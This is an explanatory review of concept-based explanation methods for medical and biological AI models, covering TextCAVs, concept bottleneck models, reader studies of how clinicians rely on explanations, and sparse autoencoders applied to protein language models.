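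This part cannot include texts, because the classifier has no activation for a sentence. A second part therefore sends each item through both maps and penalises any difference between the result and the original. For the text representation *t*, this penalty is ‖*g*(*h*(*t*)) − *t*‖, and *a* and *e* have matching terms. This helps the maps preserve the information in texts, though *g* could recover a text even if *h* mapped it to the wrong place in the classifier's space.

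To test "enlarged heart", a user enters the phrase, and *h* turns its representation into a concept vector. Multiplying this vector by the gradient of a class score gives the score's sensitivity to the concept, as in TCAV. Nicolson uses the layer just before the output, where the gradient is the same for every image, so the test needs no images once the maps exist. He acknowledges that this conflicts with his advice to test several layers.

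### A chest X-ray model that learned about tubes

Nicolson tested whether TextCAVs can reveal a fault by deliberately introducing one. He trained one network on the MIMIC-CXR collection to recognise four conditions and normal chest X-rays. He trained a second on a biased version of the data that left out patients who had atelectasis (a fully or partly collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device.

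He tested 5,000 sentences from radiology reports on both networks, took the 50 with the highest sensitivity for each class, and judged whether each was relevant to the class:

| Class | Relevant sentences, standard network | Relevant sentences, biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74% | 76% |
| Atelectasis | 56% | 4% |
| Enlarged heart | 94% | 90% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 90% | 80% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 100% |

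For atelectasis, 44 of the biased network's top 50 sentences mentioned support devices, compared with 13 of the standard network's. The change was large and mostly confined to the class with the planted bias, which is good evidence that the method can detect a strong shortcut. The standard network's 13 sentences may mean that it also relied on devices to some extent, but the linear map or the gradient could have produced the same result, and Nicolson could not tell which explanation was right.

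He also entered TextCAVs in a competition to find faults planted in a classifier of everyday photographs. The organisers had changed the training data so that certain triggers led to wrong answers. One trigger was a fork, which made the network label the picture "cicada", though only about 31% of the time. Others were small patches or a change in the style of the whole picture.

In the first part, 100 online workers saw the five words that TextCAVs produced for each of 12 faults and chose the trigger from eight options. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Success ranged from 8% to 74%. In the second part, Nicolson looked for four secret triggers himself, trying new words whenever a result seemed odd. He found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

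The second result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The organisers had told participants which classes were affected, and Nicolson could compare the faulty network with a clean one, which a hospital usually doesn't have. All four triggers were objects with common names, and he thinks he probably would not have found a change of style. TextCAVs is therefore most useful to an engineer who can follow up a suspicion, and its word lists are much less useful on their own.

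### Searching for changes that flip a diagnosis

In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) at Iowa State University and the Mayo Clinic built a bottleneck on top of an existing ultrasound classifier for ovarian masses. They used a linear map to translate the classifier's activations into BiomedCLIP's space. They took 34 concepts from clinical records, including solid parts, papillary projections (small growths on the inner wall of a cyst) and ascites (fluid in the abdomen). The final diagnosis is a weighted sum of the concept values.

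When this model makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm searches for a change in the concept values that would correct it. The algorithm ranks the concepts by how strongly the correct class's score responds to them. It sets the first concept to 0 and then to 1, checking the prediction each time. If neither value corrects the prediction, it tries all four combinations of values for the first two concepts, then all eight for the first three, and so on up to a limit.

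Take an invented model that predicts cancer if this score is above zero:

score = 1.5 × solid + 1.0 × papillary + 0.4 × ascites − 1.6

For one malignant mass, the concept values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and the score is −0.2, so the model misses the cancer. Setting "solid" to 0 lowers the score to −1.1, but setting it to 1 raises the score to 0.4 and changes the prediction to malignant. The researchers would add the corrected values (1, 0.3, 0.5) to the training data with the label "malignant" and retrain only the weights of the final sum.

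The results on ultrasound images were mixed:

| Model | Accuracy, first test set | AUC, first test set | Accuracy, second test set | AUC, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.730 | 0.840 |
| Bottleneck before retraining | 0.850 | 0.916 | 0.740 | 0.839 |
| Bottleneck after retraining | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.753 | 0.839 |

On the first test set, 164 samples similar to the training data, the bottleneck made about seven more mistakes than the original models, and retraining did not help. On the second set, 644 samples from a different distribution, retraining led to about eight fewer mistakes. The unchanged AUC suggests that retraining moved the cut-off between benign and malignant without making the model better at ranking the cases. On a separate set of 1,000 chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 57% to 59% and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.84. Labels from similarity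 alone can be weak. When CLIP chose among the five findings in the X-ray set by similarity, without further training, it was right 33.9% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

Thapa and colleagues say that the flips separate causes from spurious correlations. But a flip, like any correction in a bottleneck model, only shows how the final sum uses a value. If the list included the type of scanner, and the hospital used one scanner for most of its suspicious masses, then changing "scanner" could flip the prediction too. To tell a cause from a spurious correlation, someone has to know that scanners don't cause cancer, or test the model on masses where the scanner and the disease don't go together. Clinical experts reviewed the predictions and the flips, but the paper gives no figures for their verdicts.

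The set of changes may also include unnecessary concepts. If the algorithm succeeds after changing the first two concepts, changing the second alone might have been enough. The model also already gives the right answer for every corrected example, because the algorithm keeps only examples that the model gets right. Retraining on them therefore tends to strengthen the weights that produced the flip to the right answer, whether those weights respond to a sign of cancer or to the scanner.

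### Taking the concepts from the model itself

The Mayo Clinic model depends on a list of concepts from outside the network, which may leave out something the network uses. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan take the concepts from the network instead. They first use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the network's activations as a combination of features, then have OpenAI's GPT-4.1 name each feature. They show it ten images that strongly activate the feature and ten that do not activate it, with five of these chosen to look similar to the first ten. They don't allow it to use the name of a class, such as a bird species, as a concept.

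A name given in this way is only a guess about what the feature responds to, so the researchers don't use the features directly as the bottleneck. Instead, they have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. Half of these images activate the feature. The researchers then train a new concept layer on the labels, and a weighted sum of its outputs gives the answer. Labelling images in grids of 25 makes the process affordable but slightly less accurate.

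They also limit how many concepts can contribute to a prediction, because leakage is hard to measure without true labels. De Santis and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced a bottleneck's concepts with random words and reached similar accuracy. Reaching similar accuracy with random words is harder when only a few concepts can contribute, and a person can read the whole explanation.

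MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* reports that the method used five concepts per prediction and was more accurate than other bottleneck models on tasks that included identifying bird species and skin lesions. De Santis acknowledges in the article that ordinary networks were still more accurate. The method's advantage over the other bottleneck models supports the idea that a network's own concepts suit its task better than a list written in advance. For medical use, the concept names and labels would still need checking, since a language model produced both and a wrong name would probably lead to matching errors in the labels.

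*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method with an extra filter. A language model scores the candidate concepts, and the researchers discard low-scoring ones, such as those that describe the background. This is sensible for building a new model but a drawback for auditing the original one, because the filter removes the concepts that would reveal the model's reliance on a ruler or a chest tube.

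### Adding clinical guidelines

Radiologists also follow rules about how findings combine. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes MedCBR, a breast cancer system that uses such rules. For each training image, a vision-language model receives the expert's concept labels, the diagnosis and a summary of the BI-RADS guideline, and writes a short report. The researchers then train a CLIP model to match images with these reports and to predict the concepts and the diagnosis. For a new patient, a separate language model receives the predictions and the guideline and writes an explanation.

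MedCBR's AUC was slightly higher than that of a comparable image model without concepts. The difference between models with and without expert labels was much larger:

| Model | Source of concept labels | AUC, ultrasound | AUC, mammography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | Language model and image-text similarity | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| AdaCBM, a label-free bottleneck adapted to medicine | Language model and image-text similarity | 0.879 | 0.756 |
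| CLIP bottleneck | Experts | 0.918 | 0.818 |
| CLIP without concepts | None | 0.935 | 0.824 |
| MedCBR | Experts | 0.942 | 0.840 |

The label-free bottleneck did little better than chance on ultrasound. Harmanani and colleagues note that automatically generated concepts can omit clinically important features. Adapting the method to medical images closed most of the gap on ultrasound but less of it on mammograms. MedCBR does not reduce the labelling work. A radiologist marked 15 concepts on the ultrasound images, and the researchers name this work as their main limitation.

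MedCBR is also not a true bottleneck, because its CLIP model predicts the diagnosis directly from the image, alongside the concepts. The language model explains the result afterwards. A doctor who corrects a concept would change the language model's input but not the CLIP model's estimate of cancer.

The study's most useful result is that a system's explanations can sound right even when it misses most cancers. A radiologist who did not know the true diagnoses scored the reasoning of several systems on 20 cases. MedGemma, a small medical vision-language model from Google, scored 99% on ultrasound images and 100% on mammograms for assigning the correct BI-RADS category to the findings it described. But it detected only 35% of the cancers in the ultrasound images and 45% in the mammograms. MedCBR scored lower on the same measure, 86% and 80%, but detected 82.5% and 78.7% of the cancers. Radiologists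 had detected 93.9% and 90.8%, with more false alarms.

MedGemma applied the guideline correctly to findings that often did not match the image. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that such models pick the concepts that give the simplest explanation, avoiding conflicting signs. All the language models in the comparison were small, with 4 to 11 billion parameters. Larger ones may read images better, but a score for following the guideline would not measure that.

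### Whether the concept is in the right place

A report describes a whole examination and rarely identifies the pixels that show a particular finding. A model trained on images and reports could therefore associate the words "pleural effusion" with chest drains, much as the collapsed-lung networks relied on them. To check for this, researchers need to locate the evidence for a concept in the image, a task called concept grounding.

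*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the maps that several bottleneck models produce for their concepts. Some maps covered broad areas, and others marked the background. On chest X-rays, the maps for different findings often overlapped.

Their alternative uses an image generator, which represents each picture as a code and can rebuild the picture from it. They train the concept predictor on these codes. To locate "irregular streaks", they shift the code toward that concept in steps of different sizes, rebuild the picture each time and record which pixels change most. The map shows the pixels recorded at least five times. These maps look more precise, but the researchers judged them only by eye. Their skin images came with expert outlines that they could have used to measure the maps' precision. The generator may also change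 other features that usually accompany the streaks, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge for large steps.

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *ViConEx-Med*, did measure the overlap. Their system learns from labels that give only the presence or absence of each concept, and it produces a map for each one. They compared its maps and those of five other methods with expert outlines, using the Dice score:

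Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of the map + area of the outline)

If an outline covers 100 pixels, the map covers 300, and they share 80, the score is 160 ÷ 400, or 40%. On photographs of the retina, where the concepts were lesions caused by diabetes, no method did much better than this:

| Method | F1 score for presence | Dice score for location |
|---|---|---|
| MICA | 80.5% | 34.0% |
| CLAT | 79.4% | 25.0% |
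| ViConEx-Med, full version | 77.6% | 40.2% |
| MCTformer+ | 76.3% | 33.9% |
| ExpLICD | 75.2% | 28.7% |
| CCBE | 62.3% | 38.2% |

How well a method predicts a lesion's presence is a poor guide to how well it locates the lesion. CLAT, designed for retinal disease, had the second-best score for presence and the worst for location. On several sets of skin images, most methods had Dice scores above 60%, probably because the concepts there often cover much of a large, central lesion.

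A low Dice score doesn't prove that a label depends on the wrong evidence, because the map may be inaccurate. A more direct test would be to hide the outlined lesion and check whether the concept's score falls. Both checks need expert outlines, but not for every image. The retinal test set contained 225 photographs, so a hospital could test automatic labels with far less expert time than labeling a whole training set would take.

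## What concept explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even if a model names the right finding in the right place, a doctor still makes the diagnosis. To learn how explanations affect that decision, researchers run reader studies, in which clinicians judge cases with and without a model's help. A claim that explanations "help" may refer to any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
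|---|---|---|
| Trust | The clinician's attitude toward the model | A rating, for example from 1 to 10 |
| Confidence | How sure the clinician is of her own decision | A rating |
| Reliance | How far the model's advice changes her decision | Her decisions before and after the advice |
| Accuracy | Whether her final decision is right | A comparison with a biopsy or another reference |

These outcomes can diverge. A doctor may follow software she distrusts because she has no better information, and a doctor who trusts the software may confidently follow its wrong advice.

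### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 30 weeks old. The model's estimate is 24 weeks, and she changes hers to 26. The weight of advice is (30 − 26) ÷ (30 − 24), or 0.67, so she moved two thirds of the way toward the model's estimate. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

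The weight of advice doesn't show whether she was right to move. If the fetus is really 25 weeks old, her error fell from five weeks to one. If it is 31 weeks old, her error rose from one week to five. Nicolson therefore also asks whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one:

| | Model was closer to the truth | Model was further from the truth |
|---|---|---|
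| Clinician moved toward the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician did not | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

This classification ignores how much the clinician's estimate changed. If the model's estimate of 25 weeks is correct, a clinician who moves from 30 weeks to 29.5 would count as relying on it appropriately, although most of the error remains.

For a diagnosis such as "melanoma" or "nevus", researchers often report agreement, the share of cases in which the clinician's answer matches the model's. Agreement overstates reliance, because the clinician may have reached the same answer alone. The most important measure for safety is how often clinicians agree with the model when it is wrong. Some studies cannot measure this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which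 the advice was correct.

### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' terms

The melanoma system that Chanda and colleagues built names the signs it has detected and outlines them on the image. To test its effect, they ran a reader study that 116 clinicians completed, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Each diagnosed 15 images of melanomas and nevi, one of which was an unannounced repeat. The clinicians worked without help in the first phase, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw both the diagnosis and the explanation in the third. Each clinician saw the same images in all three phases, which were at least two weeks apart.

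The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a clinician identified correctly:

| | No help | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis alone accounted for almost all of the gain in accuracy. Adding the explanation made no significant difference (*p* = 0.34). With it, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. The system's balanced accuracy was 81%, so a clinician who copied every diagnosis would probably have done better than the average participant.

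Explanations did raise average confidence, from about 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and average trust, from about 6.7 to 7.0. Both are increases of roughly 3.5%, calculated by combining the paper's average ratings for the system's certain and uncertain predictions. The paper reports increases of 12% and 18%, probably because it averaged the percentage change of each rating. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%.

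Practice may also explain part of the increase, since no group saw the images a third time without explanations. The third phase added outlines and the system's stated certainty as well as the names of the signs, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the concepts.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy when they saw only the diagnosis, and the largest drop when they also saw the explanation. Perhaps they mostly accepted the diagnosis when they saw it alone, but began to question it when they saw the explanation, without the experience to judge the signs. The study did not test this.

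### A second melanoma study

The follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the system's diagnosis, then at least two weeks later with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013), or about one extra correct diagnosis on the 16 images for every two dermatologists. Among the 25 who took part on site, the increase from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant, although an effect this small could easily go undetected in a group of that size.

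The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, the classifier was more accurate, and the display showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident. As in the first study, everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed.

The researchers had also changed how the system reached its diagnosis. The earlier version diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two signs of it. The new version predicts the diagnosis and the signs through separate outputs, which let the researchers train it on images without concept labels. The diagnosis is therefore no longer based on the signs shown. A dermatologist can still check whether a sign is present, but rejecting it would not change the system's answer. The explanations may have improved dermatologists' decisions by directing their attention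 to part of the lesion, whether or not they described the model's reasoning.

When the dermatologists agreed with the system, eye tracking showed their eyes resting on an average of 14.2 points per case without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra looking as deeper engagement, but hard lesions could also cause both the disagreement and the longer search. Either way, the dermatologists examined lesions less thoroughly when the system's answer matched their own, which is a risk when both are wrong.

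### Sonographers and lookalike images

Nicolson used a different kind of explanation, which compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are parts of training images. The model uses a weighted sum of these similarities to estimate the age of a fetus within a range of about two weeks. The user sees the most important prototypes with heat maps. This is related to concept-based explanation, but the prototypes are not labelled with concepts. If a fetal head resembles one from a 30-week scan, the user has to guess whether the skull, the brain or the image quality produced the match.

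Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training, each judged 65 images in three stages. They normally work out fetal age from measurements, which the study did not provide, so they were doing an unfamiliar task. The stages were at least 24 hours apart:

| | No help | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
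| Weight of advice | – | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 66% | 69% |
| Under-reliance | – | 22% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | – | 12% | 10% |

Again, most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain with explanations was not significant. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so participants would have done better to follow it more closely. The model's accuracy also helps explain the low rate of over-reliance, since users can rarely reach a worse answer by following an accurate model.

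After seeing the explanations, participants relied on the model slightly more and felt more confident in their own estimates, but they reported trusting the model less. If Nicolson had measured only trust, he might have concluded that the explanations did harm.

Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Some found the explanations helpful and others did not, with few in between. Average error fell for six of the ten, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for the other four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

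Participants' opinions of the explanations poorly predicted the explanations' effect. The participant whose error rose most wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer. Another called the explanations "very confusing" but did about as well as before. Nicolson cites an earlier study of prescribing decisions that also found no correlation between how useful doctors considered explanations and how much the explanations influenced them.

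He suspects that trust fell because the prototypes did not match the way sonographers judge age by eye. Several comments support this, including one participant's remark that the model used an area at the front of the skull where a person would see mainly image artefacts. But the study had ten participants and did not test a version of the model that named its concepts, so it cannot show that familiar terms would have worked better.

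### Explanations as a guard against biased models

Hospitals also hope that explanations will help doctors notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by deliberately including biased models. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the models' predictions with heat-map explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

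According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), the clinicians studied were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and its explanations than without AI. Biased predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

This result concerns heat maps, and a concept explanation might do better in some cases. A doctor who reads "chest drain" as the main reason for diagnosing a collapsed lung can see the mistake at once, but only if "chest drain" is among the concepts. Neither melanoma study tested this, because neither used a deliberately biased model.

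Heat maps may add little even when a model works well. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant.

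### Pathologists who search by concept

In all of these studies, clinicians could only read an explanation and accept or reject the advice. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, SMILY, that gave pathologists concepts they could adjust. SMILY takes an image of a patient's tissue and finds similar images from earlier patients, along with their diagnoses. A pathologist who is unsure how severe a prostate cancer is can compare the tissue with these cases.

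Which images count as similar depends on what the pathologist is looking for. During several months of design work, three pathologists told Cai and colleagues that they might care about inflammation at one moment and want to ignore it the next. The researchers therefore added three tools that let pathologists crop the image to the region that matters, mark search results as good examples, or use sliders to ask for more or less of a concept such as "fused glands".

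Each slider uses a concept vector. SMILY represents every image as a point given by 128 numbers and shows the stored images nearest to the patient's. Moving the slider shifts the search point:

*q*′ = *q* + α*v*

Here *q* is the point for the patient's image, *v* is the concept vector, and α depends on the position of the slider. In an invented two-dimensional space, let *q* be (2, 1) and *v*, for "fused glands", be (0, 1). Image A lies at (2, 1.5) and image B at (2.5, 3), so A is nearer to *q*. With α = 2, the search point moves from *q* to (2, 3) and B becomes the nearest image, without any change to the network.

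In two evaluations, pathologists found the images more useful for diagnosis, trusted the system more and preferred it to a traditional interface. Their diagnostic accuracy did not fall, but Cai and colleagues do not claim that it rose. The comparison tested all three tools together, so the benefit cannot be credited to the concept sliders alone.

Pathologists also used the tools in ways the researchers had not intended. They changed a search to see how the algorithm would respond, to test how likely a diagnosis was, and to work out whether a strange result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. Being able to experiment like this is a practical advantage over an explanation that a doctor can only read. If the "fused glands" slider mostly brings up inflamed tissue, the pathologist can see that something is wrong with the concept vector. A radiologist can learn something similar by correcting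 a value in a concept bottleneck model and seeing how the answer changes.

A slider can also help a pathologist find only the images that support her first guess. The pathologists who worked with Cai and colleagues said they wanted to see similar images from other diagnoses, in case they had overlooked a possibility. A search tool can help by returning cases from several diagnoses.

### When a match is persuasive

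Experts can check explanations given in their own terms, which is a clear advantage. If a system reports a blue-white veil and a dermatologist cannot find one, she has a specific reason to doubt its diagnosis. The first melanoma study, by Chanda and colleagues, offers some evidence that clinicians make such comparisons. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the system more if its signs overlapped with those they had chosen in the first phase (correlation 0.23).

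For nevi, the correlation between overlap and trust was slightly negative (−0.1). The system's most common explanation there was "melanoma simulator", a benign mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had applied this label to most of the nevi, and many participants disagreed with it. Overall, the correlation was weak (0.087), but it disappeared when the researchers used the trust ratings from the phase without explanations, so the content of the explanations seems to have had some influence.

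A match between the signs a clinician sees and those the system lists can be just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong. A dermatologist who mistakes a mole for a melanoma probably believes she sees signs of melanoma. If the system makes the same mistake, it may list the same signs, and its explanation will reinforce her error. The comparison by Chanda and colleagues does not address this risk, because it combined cases in which the clinician and the system were both wrong with cases in which both were right.

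The system's training could make such matches more common. The dermatologists who labelled the images knew each diagnosis and chose the signs that explained it. The system thus learned to justify diagnoses as a dermatologist would, which is useful when it is right but can also persuade clinicians to accept a wrong diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people estimated ages from photographs of faces. Participants considered a machine more accurate and useful if its errors resembled human ones.

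Clinicians also did not trust the system less when it was uncertain. In the phase with explanations, the display showed how strong the evidence for each sign was, yet the average trust rating was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This increase was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 1.2 percentage points to an increase of 10.9, so a substantial increase in over-reliance remains possible.

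The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes a plausible explanation, which fits what a clinician expects, from a faithful one, which describes what the model computed. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation looks exactly like a faithful one. Clinicians cannot tell the two apart by reading more carefully, so developers have to test faithfulness before clinicians use the system.

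On present evidence, concept explanations modestly increase clinicians' trust and confidence, and may slightly improve their accuracy. No study described here shows that they help clinicians reject a model's wrong answers. Researchers could test this by pairing both right and wrong diagnoses with explanations that match expert reasoning and explanations that don't. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* took a step in this direction by shuffling the reasons given for an insulin dose in ten cases without telling the doctors. If shuffled reasons make doctors as confident as real ones do, the confidence comes from being given an explanation, regardless of its content.

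## Finding unnamed concepts in biological models

Dermatologists had named the blue-white veil before anyone trained a network to detect it, so they can check a claim about it. But biologists have no names for much of what a model of proteins, DNA or cells may have learned. These models are usually foundation models, large networks that researchers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one catalogue of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work. Researchers who tested a protein model only for those patterns would miss everything else it had learned.

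ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation, 2019), an early method, doesn't need a predefined list of concepts. It groups image segments by their activations and uses TCAV to score each group's influence on a class. A person then names what the segments in a group share. ACE is a poor fit for skin images because the signs in them overlap. The problem is worse for proteins, since a single amino acid can belong to a helix, a binding site and a protein family at once.

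### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer can store more concepts than it has numbers, as long as few of them occur together. Each concept gets its own direction, but the directions cannot all be at right angles, so each number helps represent several concepts. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network designed to recover the separate directions. It rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list.

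Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, use the version known as TopK:

*z* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation and *b* is a learned list of constants. The encoder, *W*enc, computes one weighted sum per feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest sums and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, *W*dec, holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value in *z* and adds the results to get the rebuilt activation, *x̂*. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

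Another version has no fixed *k* and adds an L1 penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ|*z*ᵢ|

Every active feature now adds to the loss, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. A larger λ gives more zeros and a less accurate reconstruction.

Take an invented protein model whose layer has two numbers, and a dictionary of three features. Let *b* be zero and *k* be 1, and let the encoder use the same weights as the decoder. For the activation (4, 3), the calculation is:

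| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Zinc-binding site | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Signal peptide | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 | 4.8 |

The rebuilt activation is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the loss is 1.12² + 0.84² = 1.96.

An autoencoder with a low loss can still identify the wrong features. Suppose its features for helices, zinc-binding sites and signal peptides have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An amino acid that belongs to a helix with strength 3 and a zinc-binding site with strength 4 has the activation (3, 4). The signal-peptide feature has the largest dot product with this activation, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it perfectly. The autoencoder would therefore activate the signal-peptide feature even though there is no signal peptide. An L1 penalty would favour the same mistake,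 because the penalty is smaller for one feature at 5 than for two at 3 and 4.

*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single autoencoder feature often combines several biological concepts, and proposes using known biological meanings to guide training. This may give cleaner features for known concepts, but it makes the method depend more on existing labels.

### Naming a feature from a database

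Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for a known group they share. In a cell model, the inputs are genes. Suppose the model covers 2,000 genes, and a database lists 40 of them under "DNA repair". If 6 of a feature's top 20 genes are on that list, that is far more than the average of 0.4 for 20 randomly chosen genes. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an overlap this large by chance, here less than one in 500,000. Researchers repeat the test for thousands of features and database entries, so they apply a correction that keeps the expected share of false matches low, typically below 5%.

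The match shows that "DNA repair" describes part of what activates the feature. The other 14 genes may be unrelated to repair, and the model's output may not depend on the feature. A feature without a match is just as hard to interpret, because it could be noise or biology that nobody has entered in the database.

The databases have large gaps. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) found that 5,113 of the 8,000 genes in one cell model had no assigned process in the Gene Ontology. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers interpret features in terms of what biologists have already studied.

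### Protein models

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, learned from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained L1 autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Each layer has 320 numbers, or neurons, per amino acid, and each autoencoder has 10,240 features.

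They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records where proteins have binding sites, structural domains and other properties. A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives the number of features as 2,309.

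The difference is smaller in percentage terms, since the highest counts correspond to 25% of a layer's features and 14% of its neurons. Simon and Zou report that fewer than 20% of features were labelled across layers. The range of concepts is better evidence for the method, since the features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15. Chance matches are more likely in a larger dictionary, but they cannot explain this result. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders, they found features for single types of amino acid but none for the more complex concepts.

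Whether a feature matches a known concept also depends on how researchers count matches. One feature responds to two positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature marks only 1.1% of it, and its ordinary F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the feature responds anywhere inside it, which raises the feature's recall to 100%. This is a sensible way to test which domains a feature detects, but the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" is still much broader than the two positions that activate the feature.

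Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to describe features that Swiss-Prot does not cover. Claude wrote a description of each feature from example proteins, then used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. For 1,200 randomly chosen features, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. Claude also saw Swiss-Prot's notes on the proteins, so this approach is still partly subject to the streetlight effect.

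Gujral, Bafna and colleagues published a related study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* reports that this team, too, used Claude, which added protein names, families and related pathways.

None of these matches shows that ESM-2 uses a feature. Simon and Zou tested whether it uses three features that respond to the amino acid glycine at every third position, a pattern typical of collagen. They increased the features' values at one glycine and hid the amino acid three positions later. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position, even though they had not increased the features there. Increasing features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were increased. This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses the three features, but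 the pattern they respond to is very simple.

Adams and colleagues studied a larger version of ESM-2, with 650 million parameters. In a blinded comparison, experts judged roughly 80% of the features interpretable, but very few of the neurons. Many features were narrower than the terms biologists use. For example, separate features responded to the start of an alpha helix (a common coiled structure), to helices buried inside the protein, and to helices of a certain length, but no single feature represented the alpha helix as a whole. Other features responded strongly to only one protein family.

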